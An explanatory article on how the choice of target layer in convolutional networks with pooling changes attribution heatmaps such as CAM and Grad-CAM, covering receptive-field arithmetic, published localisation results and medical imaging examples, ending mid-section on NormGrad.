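# How the choice of layer changes attribution maps in convolutional networks with pooling

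## How a convolutional network shrinks an image, and how a heatmap is read from a layer

An attribution map is a heatmap that assigns each location in an image a share of the responsibility for a neural network's answer. If a network labels a photograph "tiger cat", the map should be bright where the evidence for that label lies. People who build or audit image classifiers use these maps to check whether a correct answer is based on the relevant part of the image. Birchfield (2026) gives an example in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, lecture notes that he had an AI model write. He trained a network to tell cats from cars after adding a white square, 5 pixels wide, to the corner of every car image in the training set. The network scored 98% on test images with the square and 63% on those without it. On the images with the square, the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the square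 96% of the time with one kind of map and 100% with another, so anyone who looked at the maps would have noticed the shortcut.

A convolutional neural network processes an image in a sequence of layers. Every layer up to the last few has its own grid of numbers, and anyone computing an attribution map must choose which layer's grid to compute it for. The chosen layer is called the target layer. With the same network, image and method, an early target layer tends to give a detailed map that changes little when the class changes. A late target layer gives a map that depends on the class, but its grid is so coarse that a small object may cover only a cell or two. Both effects come from the way the layers mix and shrink the image.

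### Convolution, channels, stride and pooling

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns this stack of grids into a new stack. It slides a small block of weights, called a kernel or filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. The sum becomes one cell of a new grid.

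The filter covers all channels at once. A "3 by 3" filter on a colour image therefore holds 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, as Birchfield points out, and on a layer with 512 channels it holds 4,608. Each filter produces one grid, called an activation map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 activation maps, which are the input channels of the next layer. After each convolution, the network sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU.

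Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, stress two properties of convolution that matter for heatmaps. Each output depends on only a few inputs, and the same weights apply at every location. If a pattern moves two pixels to the right in the image, the response to it moves two cells to the right in the activation map. We can lay a layer's grid over a photograph and read it as a map only because positions in the grid correspond to positions in the image.

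The stride is the distance between two neighbouring positions of the filter. At a stride of 2 the output has about half as many cells a side, which, as Dumoulin and Visin note, amounts to computing every output and keeping only every other one. Padding is a border of zeros around the input that lets the filter reach the edge. For an input of *i* cells a side, a filter of size *k*, padding *p* and stride *s*, the output has

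$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

cells a side. A 3 by 3 filter with padding 1 and stride 1 takes 224 cells to 224 cells, and so leaves the size alone.

Pooling shrinks an activation map by replacing each small window with one number, its maximum or average. It treats each channel separately and has no learned weights. The same formula applies with zero padding, so 2 by 2 windows with a stride of 2 reduce a side of 224 cells to 112.

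VGG16 is a convenient example because it combines these parts in a very regular pattern. Simonyan and Zisserman developed its family of networks at Oxford's Visual Geometry Group to test how far depth alone improves accuracy when all filters are small (*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, 2014). According to *MalFake* (2023), a paper on fake-news detection that uses the network, VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers, all with 3 by 3 filters, a stride of 1 and enough padding to preserve the size. They are grouped in blocks that each end in 2 by 2 maximum pooling with a stride of 2. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output depends on every input, and the last gives one score per class. The table below starts from a 224 by 224 image. Its channel counts agree with the layer-by-layer description in *Learning in Wilson-Cowan model for metapopulation*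 (2024), and the next few paragraphs explain the arithmetic behind the last two columns.

| Position in VGG16 | Cells a side | Channels | Pixels between neighbouring cells | Receptive field, pixels a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1, last convolution | 224 | 64 | 1 | 5 |
| Block 1, pooling | 112 | 64 | 2 | 6 |
| Block 2, last convolution | 112 | 128 | 2 | 14 |
| Block 2, pooling | 56 | 128 | 4 | 16 |
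| Block 3, last convolution | 56 | 256 | 4 | 40 |
| Block 3, pooling | 28 | 256 | 8 | 44 |
| Block 4, last convolution | 28 | 512 | 8 | 92 |
| Block 4, pooling | 14 | 512 | 16 | 100 |
| Block 5, last convolution | 14 | 512 | 16 | 196 |
| Block 5, pooling | 7 | 512 | 32 | 212 |

The grid shrinks while the number of channels grows. Birchfield describes this as trading a little detail at many positions for more detail at fewer positions. In VGG16, each pooling leaves a quarter of the cells, so the total halves even when the channels double. It falls from 3.2 million numbers in the first block to about 400,000 in the fourth, then to about 100,000 in the fifth, where the channels stay at 512. Birchfield's claim that doubling the channels after each pooling keeps the total amount of information roughly constant therefore overstates how much VGG16 retains.

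### How much of the image one cell depends on

The receptive field of a cell is the region of the input image that can affect it. One can work it out layer by layer:

new field = old field + (kernel size − 1) × accumulated stride

The accumulated stride is the product of the strides of all earlier layers, in other words the number of pixels between neighbouring cells of the grid that the layer takes in. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the equivalent closed form, a sum over all layers:

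$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

A pixel has a receptive field of 1. The first convolution of VGG16 raises the field to 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 pixels, and the second raises it to 5. The pooling window is 2 cells wide, so it adds 1 × 1 and brings the field to 6. After pooling, neighbouring cells are 2 pixels apart, so each convolution in the second block adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, which gives 10 and 14, and then 16 after pooling. In the third block each convolution adds 8 pixels, which gives 24, 32 and 40, and then 44 after pooling. The convolutions in the fourth block give 60, 76 and 92, and pooling gives 100. Those in the fifth give 132, 164 and 196, and pooling gives 212. Araujo and colleagues also list a final field of 212 pixels for VGG16, with an accumulated stride of 32.

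Pooling causes most of this growth. A convolution in the first block widens the receptive field by 2 pixels, while the same convolution in the fifth block widens it by 32, because the cells it combines are 16 pixels apart. Without the five pooling layers, the thirteen 3 by 3 convolutions would have a receptive field only 27 pixels wide.

A cell in the last convolutional layer depends on a much larger area of the image than the patch it occupies in a heatmap. The layer has 14 cells a side, so on a 224-pixel image each cell gets a patch 16 pixels wide. The cell's receptive field is 196 pixels wide, which is more than twelve times the width of the patch and gives it about 150 times the area. By the formula of Araujo and colleagues for the centre of a receptive field, each cell's field is centred exactly on its patch. But the fields of two cells side by side share 180 of their 196 columns of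 pixels. Only the four central cells have fields that lie wholly inside the image. A corner cell's field covers 106 pixels a side of the image, and the rest of it is padding. A pixel in the middle of the image can affect 144 of the layer's 14 × 14 = 196 cells.

A cell in a deep layer depends on a larger region of the image than a cell in an early layer, so it has more context. A region 5 pixels wide is too small to distinguish a cat's ear from the corner of a roof, but one 196 pixels wide holds most of the cat. However, deep layers locate features less precisely, and at the last convolutional layer two features 10 pixels apart may fall into the same cell. People sometimes call this a "loss of spatial context", which confuses the loss of precision with a loss of context. A method that corrects imprecise placement does not necessarily supply missing context, or vice versa.

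The receptive field is also an outer limit on which pixels can affect a cell. Pixels near its centre can affect the cell through more routes. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence has the shape of a Gaussian and occupies only a fraction of the full field, which they call the effective receptive field.

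### One pooling window, forwards and backwards

Many attribution methods start from a gradient. The network produces a score *y* for a class *c*, and the gradient of *y* with respect to one cell is the rate at which *y* would change if that cell's activation rose slightly while all other cells in the layer stayed fixed. Software computes the gradients for a whole layer in one backward pass, which runs from the score towards the image. The backward pass affects position differently from the forward pass, as a single pooling window can show.

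Take a 2 by 2 window with 1 and 5 in the top row and 2 and 3 in the bottom row. Maximum pooling outputs 5, and average pooling outputs 11 / 4 = 2.75. Rearranging the four numbers changes neither output, so the output doesn't show where the 5 was. Later layers use only this output, so the network's scores would be the same if the 5 had been in the bottom left corner. Dumoulin and Visin call this property invariance to small translations. Designers of classifiers usually want it, because moving a cat by one pixel doesn't change the correct label.

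Suppose the backward pass delivers a gradient of 0.8 to the output of this window. Under average pooling, each of the four inputs contributed a quarter of its value, so each receives 0.2. Under maximum pooling, a slight increase in the 1, the 2 or the 3 would not have changed the output, so the whole 0.8 goes to the 5 in the top right position and the other three positions receive zero. The software can do this because it stored the activations, or the position of the maximum, during the forward pass.

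The backward pass of maximum pooling restores a position that the forward pass dropped, so a gradient map at an early layer can have fine detail even though five pooling layers stand between that layer and the score. The detail correctly shows which cell supplied the 5. It does not show that the cell's exact position mattered to the answer, because position within the window had no effect.

Convolution differs in both the forward and backward passes because it mixes neighbouring cells. Dumoulin and Visin write the convolution of a 4 by 4 grid with a 3 by 3 filter as a table of weights with 4 rows and 16 columns. The forward pass uses this table to turn 16 numbers into 4, and the backward pass uses its transpose to spread 4 gradients over 16 positions. A corner cell of the input contributes to one output and receives a gradient only from that output, while each of the four central cells contributes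 to all four outputs and receives a sum of four terms. Over many layers, the gradient from a single deep cell spreads across its whole receptive field, with the most paths leading to the middle.

Pooling does not necessarily erase all information about position within a window. The filters before a pooling layer can respond to arrangements, such as an edge with something dark on its left, so the channel that responds carries some information about where things were. A heatmap adds the channels together, so it cannot show information that depends on which channel responded.

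### From gradients to a heatmap

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel *k* at row *i* and column *j* of the target layer, and $y^c$ is the score of class *c*. The simplest heatmap uses only the gradient, usually with the image as the target layer, and is bright where a small change to a pixel would change the score most. Birchfield calls these pixel-level maps noisy. They also leave out how strongly the network responded at each location, which the next method includes.

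Gradient times activation multiplies the two quantities at each location and then sums over the channels:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, A^k_{ij}$$

Some papers call gradient times activation "linear approximation" or "input times gradient". It is a linear approximation because it estimates how much the score would drop if the activation were set to zero, assuming the score kept changing at its current rate. In the pooling window above, where the pooled value has a gradient of 0.8, max pooling gives the top right cell 5 × 0.8 = 4 and the other cells nothing. Average pooling gives the four cells 0.2, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6. In both cases the total equals the pooled value times its gradient (4 and 2.2), so this method preserves total attribution through a pooling layer.

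Class activation mapping, or CAM, is older than Grad-CAM and needs no gradient at all, but it works only for one kind of network. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, considered networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, which reduces each activation map to a single number, and then into one layer of weights. If $w^c_k$ is the weight from channel *k* to class *c*, the map is

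$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k \, A^k_{ij}$$

Unlike in most attribution maps, the cells in this one sum to the class score, apart from a constant factor and a bias term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero. VGG16's final layers don't allow such a map, so they removed everything after the last convolutional layer, added another convolution with 1,024 channels, global average pooling and a new output layer, and then trained the modified network further. It left the right class out of its top five guesses for 12.2% of images, up slightly from 11.4% for the original network.

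Cutting there also removed the fifth pooling layer, so the map had 14 cells a side instead of 7. Zhou and colleagues report that this helped with localisation, meaning how well a map falls on the object of the class. To measure it, they kept the part of the map above 20% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected piece and compared the box with one drawn by a person. GoogLeNet, another classifier, had a localisation error of 49.3% (again over five guesses) in its original form with 7 cells a side, and 43.0% in a modified form with 14, although the modified network was slightly worse at naming the object. They attribute the difference to the coarse grid. They are probably right, but the modified network also had fewer of the old layers and an extra new one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the grid.

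Grad-CAM lifts the restriction on the network's ending. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights of CAM with gradients, which exist for any differentiable network. The method computes the gradient of the class score at every cell of the target layer, averages the gradients of each channel over all locations, uses the averages as weights for the activation maps, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

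$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha^c_k \, A^k_{ij} \Big)$$

Here *Z* is the number of cells in the grid, which is 196 for the last convolutional layer of VGG16. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because cells with negative values are likely to belong to other classes, and they found that localisation got worse without this step.

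Grad-CAM differs from gradient times activation by averaging each channel's gradients. If the 2 by 2 window were the whole target layer, with a single channel, the gradients under maximum pooling would be 0, 0.8, 0 and 0, and their mean 0.2. Grad-CAM would multiply every activation by 0.2, giving 0.2, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6, the same map as for average pooling. The 3 in the bottom right corner gets 0.6 even though it had no effect on the score, because averaging discards the position that the backward pass had restored. The loss is greater when a channel's gradients vary more from place to place, which may partly explain why Selvaraju and colleagues saw Grad-CAM maps deteriorate at earlier layers.

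Averaging the gradient over locations loses no information when a network ends in the way CAM requires. Every cell of a channel then contributes to the score with the same weight, so the gradient at every location is $w^c_k / Z$, which is also its mean. CAM, Grad-CAM and gradient times activation therefore agree, apart from the constant *Z* and the removal of negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues prove this for CAM and Grad-CAM. The methods differ only when the layers after the target layer treat locations differently, as the fully connected layers of VGG16 do even when the target is the last convolutional layer.

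In all three formulas, the activations do not depend on the class being explained, because the network computes them once per image. Only the gradients or weights change between "cat" and "dog". Class sensitivity, or how much a map changes with the class being explained, therefore comes entirely from the gradients or weights. If the gradients for two classes are nearly proportional, the maps will look alike however different the classes are.

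### Stretching the map, and the part of the network it explains

A map from the last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 196 values, while the image has 50,176 pixels. Upsampling stretches the map to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the values at the nearest cell centres. The resulting smooth blob looks more detailed than the original grid, but interpolation adds no information, and the blob's soft edges follow the spacing of the cells instead of the outline of any object.

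The size of a heatmap's cells can matter a lot in practice. In *Automatic diagnosis and classification of breast surgical samples with dynamic full-field OCT*, Scholler, Mandache and colleagues (2023) applied Grad-CAM to an adapted VGG16 that classified microscope images of breast tissue, each 1.3 millimetres wide. They report that each cell of the resulting map is 45 micrometres wide. They propose using such maps to draw a surgeon's attention to suspicious regions. A rough location may well be enough for that, but tracing the edge of a tumour would require more precision.

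Behind upsampling lies an assumption about how a cell relates to the pixels under it, and this becomes clearer once one sees which part of the network a map explains. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, write the full network as two functions, one after the other:

$$f_{\text{full}} = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}$$

$f_{\text{pre}}$ maps the image to the activations of the target layer, and $f_{\text{explain}}$, the head, maps those activations to the class scores. An attribution method works on the head alone and treats the activations as if they were its input image. Any layer with a grid can be the target layer. If the target layer is the image itself, $f_{\text{pre}}$ does nothing and the head is the entire network, which has 16 weight layers in VGG16. If the target layer is the last convolution of VGG16's third block, the head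 has 9 weight layers. If it is the last convolutional layer of the network, the head has one pooling layer and 3 fully connected layers.

In that last case, a bright cell means that the head relied on that cell. It doesn't show which pixels in the cell's 196-pixel-wide receptive field made it active, because that depends on the thirteen convolutional layers before the cut, which the attribution does not analyse. Upsampling spreads the cell's value over a patch of pixels around its centre, on the assumption that those pixels made the cell active. This assumption has some support because influence is concentrated near the centre of the field, but the formulas don't guarantee it. It matters much less for an early target layer, where the patch and the field are nearly the same size. However, the gradients must then pass back through many more layers to reach the target.

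Researchers disagree about where a map should come from. Many use the last convolutional layer, where the activations carry the most information about the class, and accept its coarse grid. Others argue for earlier layers, provided the method keeps the gradient at each location instead of averaging gradients across locations. Some combine maps from several layers, using the late ones to identify the class and the early ones for fine detail. Others change the network, for example by adding attention gates. These are trained components that multiply each location of an intermediate layer by a weight between 0 and 1, which they compute with the help of a deeper layer.

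## The case for the last convolutional layer

In a network like VGG16, the last convolutional layer is the last place where a cell still corresponds to a position in the image, because the fully connected layers after it mix all positions together. It has also been through more processing than any earlier layer with a grid, so its channels tend to respond to parts of objects rather than just edges or patches of colour. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues therefore expect the last convolutional layers to offer "the best compromise between high-level semantics and detailed spatial information".

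For networks that allow CAM, Zhou and colleagues have an even stronger argument for using the last convolutional layer. A map at that layer involves no approximation, because its cells add up to the class score.

### The class score as a sum over cells

Suppose that the last convolutional layer has *Z* cells in each channel, that global average pooling follows it, and that one linear layer turns the averages into class scores. Pooling reduces channel *k* to its average:

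$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The linear layer multiplies each average by a weight and adds a bias $b^c$:

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k F_k$$

Substituting the first equation into the second and swapping the order of the sums gives

$$y^c = b^c + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} = b^c + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}$$

The inner sum over channels is the CAM formula, so the score is the average of the map's cells plus the bias.

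For example, a layer might have four cells and two channels. In one channel, the top left cell has an activation of 4 and the others have 0. In the other, the top left cell has 2, the top right has 6, and the bottom cells have 0. The channel averages are 1 and 2. If the weights for "cat" are 3 and 1, the score without the bias is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The map has 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14 in the top left cell and 6 in the top right, which add up to 20, four times the score. If the weights for "dog" are −1 and 2, the score is 3, and the map has 0 in the top left cell and 12 in the top right. The maps peak in different places even though the activations are the same for both classes. Zhou and colleagues show this with a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

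The map also gives the exact effect of removing a cell. Setting the top left activations to zero lowers the "cat" score by 14 / 4 = 3.5, whatever the other cells contain, and removing several cells lowers it by the sum of their shares. At an earlier layer, the effect of removing a cell generally depends on what the other cells contain, because more convolutions and ReLUs lie between that layer and the score.

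This exactness applies to the score, not to the probability that the network reports, which depends on the scores of all classes. To explain why the network prefers "cat" to "dog", one can subtract the "dog" map from the "cat" map. In the example this gives 14 and −6, which sum to 8, again four times the difference between the scores. Grad-CAM's last step also breaks the sum, because it sets negative cells to zero. Cogswell and colleagues included that step because leaving it out raised their localisation error from 59.7% to 75.0%, so the map that best outlines an object does not always account for the score.

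ResNet and GoogLeNet meet the condition for the identity because each ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. VGG16 does not, because it ends in three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. The first of these layers has a separate weight for every channel at every location, so no single weight describes a channel, and the ReLUs make the effect of one cell depend on the others. For such a network, Cogswell and colleagues describe Grad-CAM's channel weights as a "partial linearization" of the layers after the target, and the resulting map can mislead.

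Average pooling may also improve the maps by changing what the network learns. Under global maximum pooling, only the strongest cell of each channel affects the score, so training does little to make a channel respond to the rest of the object. Under average pooling, every cell that responds to the object adds to the score. Zhou and colleagues trained their modified GoogLeNet both ways. Classification error over five guesses was similar, at 13.2% with average pooling and 13.9% with maximum pooling. Localisation error was 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with maximum pooling, a modest difference in the direction they expected.

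### Grad-CAM maps at different layers

The identity shows that the last layer has a convenient property, but not that maps from other layers are worse. Cogswell and colleagues tested this by computing Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" at different convolutional layers of VGG16 and AlexNet, an older and shallower classifier. They report that the maps became "progressively worse" towards the earlier layers. They attribute this to the smaller receptive fields there, which limit cells to less meaningful local features. In VGG16, a cell at the end of the third block depends on a region 40 pixels wide, which may be enough for a patch of striped fur, but many things other than tiger cats have stripes.

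A ResNet with 200 layers showed a similar pattern. Maps from the last convolutional layer located a cat and a dog in the same picture, and so did maps from the other blocks in the last stage, where the grid has the same size. Maps from earlier stages failed to locate the chosen animal. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers behaved similarly. In another ResNet, part of a system that answers questions about images, maps from neighbouring layers usually differed little, but they changed more where the network reduced the dimensions of its activations. For a ResNet, then, the argument seems to support using the last stage in general rather than specifically the very last layer.

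This comparison has two weaknesses. Cogswell and colleagues judged the maps by eye on example pictures and did not score each layer. They also used only Grad-CAM, so a bad map from an early layer could be due to the layer or to the gradient averaging, and we can't tell which from the maps alone.

### Localisation results from 2015 and 2016

Cogswell and colleagues measured how well maps from the last convolutional layer locate objects, using the ImageNet localisation task. They drew boxes as Zhou and colleagues did, but with a threshold of 15% of the map's maximum instead of 20%. An answer is correct only if the network classifies the object correctly and the box fits it. The table gives their results for VGG16, which reflect the methods of the time. The last column, calculated from the columns for one guess, gives the share of correctly classified objects whose box also fits.

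| Method | Localisation error, one guess | Localisation error, five guesses | Naming error, one guess | Box fits, if the name is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the image's pixels | 61.1% | 51.5% | 30.4% | 56% |
| c-MWP | 70.9% | 63.0% | 30.4% | 42% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.5% | 46.4% | 30.4% | 62% |
| CAM, on the modified VGG16 | 57.2% | 45.1% | 33.4% | 64% |

c-MWP is a method that passes a winner-take-all signal back through the network. Grad-CAM had a lower error than CAM with one guess and a higher one with five. The last column suggests that CAM's boxes were, if anything, slightly better, and that CAM fell behind with one guess because the modified network named fewer objects correctly. Grad-CAM's real advantage here is that it leaves the network as it is.

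The pixel gradient is the closest in the table to a map from an early layer, and its boxes fit less often than those of Grad-CAM or CAM. But it differs from them in method as well as layer, and the pixel gradients went through an extra segmentation step before the boxes were drawn.

Cogswell and colleagues also used a version of the Pointing Game, which checks whether the brightest point of a map lies on the object. Their version also gives credit when the map for an absent class is too weak to count. Grad-CAM scored 70.6% and c-MWP 60.3%.

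Such results were impressive because the networks had been trained only on object names, without bounding boxes. On the ImageNet test set, the modified GoogLeNet of Zhou and colleagues reached a localisation error of 37.1% over five guesses with some hand-made rules for choosing boxes, and 42.9% without them. AlexNet, trained with boxes, had an error of 34.2%. GoogLeNet trained with boxes did much better, at 26.7%, so the maps were still no substitute for training with boxes.

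### Deeper layers separate classes better

Studying the activations directly, without gradients, avoids the problem with Grad-CAM's averaging. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each layer and left the network unchanged. Probes are relevant here because CAM also computes the class score from a weighted sum of activations. If no weighted sum at a layer can tell a cat from a dog, no choice of channel weights will give a map specific to cats.

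On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the probes for a 50-layer ResNet had these errors:

| Where the probe reads | Cells a side | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 | 99% |
| End of the second stage | 28 | 76% |
| Start of the third stage | 14 | 77% |
| End of the third stage | 14 | 51% |
| Start of the last stage | 7 | 41% |
| End of the last stage | 7 | 31% |

The error fell by 26 points within the third stage, where the grid stayed at 14 cells a side, and hardly changed when the grid shrank from 28 to 14. The extra layers seem to do more than the shrinking to make the classes easier to separate. The table also gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff in using a finer grid. Moving the target from the end of the last stage to the end of the third gives four times as many cells but raises the probe's error by 20 points.

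As Alain and Bengio point out, each layer can only pass on what it receives, so an early layer holds at least as much information about the class as a late one. The later layers rearrange that information into a form that a weighted sum can use. The probes are limited as evidence about maps because, for this ResNet, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over all locations before training them. The errors therefore measure how well the channels separate classes, but not where in the image the evidence is. Pooling may also put early layers at a disadvantage, since the arrangement of edges probably matters more than how many there are.

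Concept maps do keep the location. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of pictures that show a concept, such as "car" or "striped", and a second set, often random. At a chosen layer, it subtracts the second set's mean activations from the first set's and averages the difference over locations to get one weight per channel. The weighted sum of the activation maps, with negative values removed, shows where the network recognises the concept. This is like CAM with weights taken from example pictures, so it works at any layer and doesn't depend on the class.

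De Santis and colleagues computed concept maps for the last seven layers they selected in each of several networks, including VGG16 and a ResNet. In the earlier layers, the networks did not recognise "car" well, although the maps were finer, for example for the pews in a church. This supports what Cogswell and colleagues saw. Gradient averaging cannot explain the result here, because concept maps use no gradients.

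They also estimated how much each concept contributes to a class score using integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients on a path from zero activation to the actual activations. The contributions rose substantially with depth, and in averages over 200 images the final layer typically had the highest. But "dimples" and "spherical" contributed more to "golf ball" at earlier layers, and in a network that classified the gender of celebrities, "lipstick" and "beard" already favoured one class in earlier layers. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the gender task may be easier, and found that the exceptions for ImageNet classes depended on the network as well as the concept. The last layer is probably a safer choice for classes that require recognising a whole object than for classes that can be recognised from a simple texture or shape.

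### Small targets on a coarse grid

The main objection to the last convolutional layer is that a grid of 7 or 14 cells a side cannot show a small target. On a 224-pixel image, these cells are 32 and 16 pixels wide. If only one cell of a Grad-CAM map is active, bilinear upsampling turns it into a blob that fades to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells. The part of the blob above 15% of the maximum is 1.7 cells wide, or about 54 pixels on the coarser grid and 27 on the finer one, even if the network responded to a spot 5 pixels wide. The ImageNet task requires the predicted and true boxes to share at least half of the area they cover together. On the coarser grid, a box drawn around this part would fail for a square object less than about 38 pixels wide, even if the map peaked in the right cell. Two small objects inside the same cell would produce a single blob.

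Targets in medical scans can be this small. In *Multi-task learning for the automatic grading of enlarged perivascular space burden*, Phitidis, Whiteley and colleagues (2026) studied perivascular spaces, the fluid-filled cavities around small blood vessels in the brain. Enlarged ones are visible on MRI scans but measure less than 3 millimetres across, or about three voxels (three-dimensional pixels) at the study's resolution. Radiologists grade how many there are in each of two regions, the basal ganglia deep in the brain and the white matter of the centrum semiovale. Phitidis and colleagues trained three-dimensional ResNets to predict both grades, then used Grad-CAM on a scan with many of these spaces to see what the networks relied on.

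Their baseline network learned from the grades alone, and they describe its final-layer maps as "not very interpretable". In one of three training runs, the map was bright in the basal ganglia no matter which region's grade it was meant to explain.

The baseline's confusing final-layer maps may reflect how it had learned the task more than the coarseness of its grid. Phitidis and colleagues also trained two networks with the same sequence of grids, and their final-layer maps were easier to interpret. One received a prediction of where the spaces were as an extra input, and the other learned to mark the spaces as well as grade them. In every run of both networks, the map for the basal ganglia grade was bright in the basal ganglia. The map for the other grade was brighter outside the basal ganglia in two of three runs of the network with the extra input, and in all three runs of the network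 that marked the spaces. Both networks also graded more accurately, with a mean average precision of 60% and 64%, compared with 52% for the baseline. However, the maps come from only one scan, which is weak evidence, and all three networks received outlines of the two regions as input, which must have made the regions easier to tell apart.

A defender of the last layer can argue that a coarse map may still mark the right region, which is enough for many purposes. For example, Cogswell and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for training a segmentation network, which has to assign every pixel to an object or the background. The training method expands each starting point and fits it to the object's boundaries, so the map only has to be in the right place. The resulting outlines had an overlap score of 49.6 with the true ones, compared with 44.6 when the starting points came from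 CAM.

Knowing the region is not enough to determine whether a network grades a scan by the spaces themselves or by something else in the same part of the brain. To find out, Phitidis and colleagues examined maps from the first layer. In the network that had learned to mark the spaces, the brightest points lay on individual spaces, while the maps of the other two networks showed no sign of them. However, that network's maps highlighted spaces in both regions whichever grade they explained. Phitidis and colleagues suggest that the network may use the spaces in both regions for both grades, but the same result would be expected if maps from early layers are less sensitive to the output they explain.

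## The case for earlier layers

Cogswell and colleagues' maps don't show whether Grad-CAM fails at earlier layers because of the layers themselves or because it averages gradients. People who favour earlier layers mostly blame the averaging. They accept that a channel in the middle of a network often responds to fur or edges wherever these appear. But the gradient at each location also reflects how later layers use the response there. A map that kept these gradients instead of averaging them could have 28×28 or 56×56 cells in VGG16 and still depend on the class.

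### One channel, two animals

Suppose a target layer has one channel and two cells, one on a cat and the other on a dog. The channel responds to fur, so its activation is 1 on both animals. The gradient of the "cat" score is 3 at the cat's cell and −1 at the dog's. The gradients can differ because later layers combine the fur with its surroundings, so fur next to a cat's ears raises the "cat" score and fur next to a dog's muzzle lowers it.

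| | Cat's cell | Dog's cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of the "cat" score | 3 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 3 | −1 |

Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the mean of the two gradients, (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, so its map for "cat" is equally bright on both animals. Gradient times activation, which HiResCAM also uses, gives 3 and −1, and removing the negative value leaves only the cat. If the gradients of the "dog" score were −1 and 3, their mean would also be 1, and Grad-CAM would produce the same map for both classes.

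These gradients could not occur in a network where only global average pooling and one linear layer follow the target layer, because each channel's gradient would be the same, $w^c_k / Z$, at every location. If the fur channel has a weight of 2 and the layer has two cells, the gradient is 1 on both the cat and the dog, and both methods give each animal a value of 1. To separate the animals, the layer needs another channel that responds to only one of them. The last layer of a trained classifier usually has such channels, which is why Grad-CAM can work well there. At an earlier layer, much of the difference between the animals may lie in how the gradients vary by location.

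### Grad-CAM's accuracy at different depths

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, measured how well Grad-CAM works at different layers. They used the usual form of the Pointing Game, without the extra credit that Cogswell and colleagues gave for weak maps of absent classes. Grad-CAM produces a map for each class of object in an image, and the map scores a hit if its brightest point is on or within 15 pixels of an object of that class. The final score is the percentage of hits for each class, averaged over the classes.

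Their networks were VGG16 and a 50-layer ResNet, trained on ImageNet and then tuned on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. They ran the game on the 4,952 images in the VOC test set and on about 50,000 images from COCO, another collection, with networks tuned for it. In both collections they scored a "difficult" subset separately. An image counts as difficult for a class if objects of that class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

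Objects in photographs tend to be near the middle, so always pointing at the centre, without using the network, would score 69.6% on all VOC images and 42.4% on the difficult ones. With the ResNet, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% and 82.3% on the same two sets at the last convolutional layer. It did worse at every other layer, and at most layers it located objects less accurately than always pointing at the centre.

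Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of class sensitivity in the early activations. They measured how much a layer's average activations vary between images and, much as Alain and Bengio did with their probes, how accurately a linear classifier can predict the class from them. Both measures generally rose with depth, although the variation fell in the last two layers they examined in VGG16. Grad-CAM applies the same channel weights at every location, so its map can differ between a cat and a dog in the same image only if the activations there differ.

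Rebuffi and colleagues also tested class sensitivity by correlating VGG16's maps for its most likely and least likely class on 1,000 ImageNet images. A correlation near 1 means that the map hardly depends on the class. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, came close to 1 at every layer. Grad-CAM and gradient times activation had negative correlations, but these don't show that the maps mark different places for different classes, because a map can change its sign without changing its shape. If the fur channel had a weight of 1 for one class and −1 for another, the two maps would be opposites but would mark the same places. The Pointing Game is better evidence because it tests where the map is bright.

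### NormGrad and the best layer for each method

Rebuffi and colleagues' own method came from a different question. In a 2019 paper, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2019), in *NormGrad*, asked which parts of an image would change the network's weights most if the network trained on that image. The simplest case is a convolution with 1 by 1 filters. Let $x_u$ be the list of all channels' activations at location *u*, and $g_u$ the list of gradients that the backward pass delivers there. The gradient of the filter weights *W* is a sum over locations:

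$$\frac{dL}{dW} = \sum_u g_u x_u^\top$$

Here *L* is the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. Each location contributes a table of numbers, in which every gradient multiplies every activation. NormGrad takes the overall size of this table, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which equals the product of the lengths of the two lists:

$$m_u = \lVert g_u \rVert \, \lVert x_u \rVert$$

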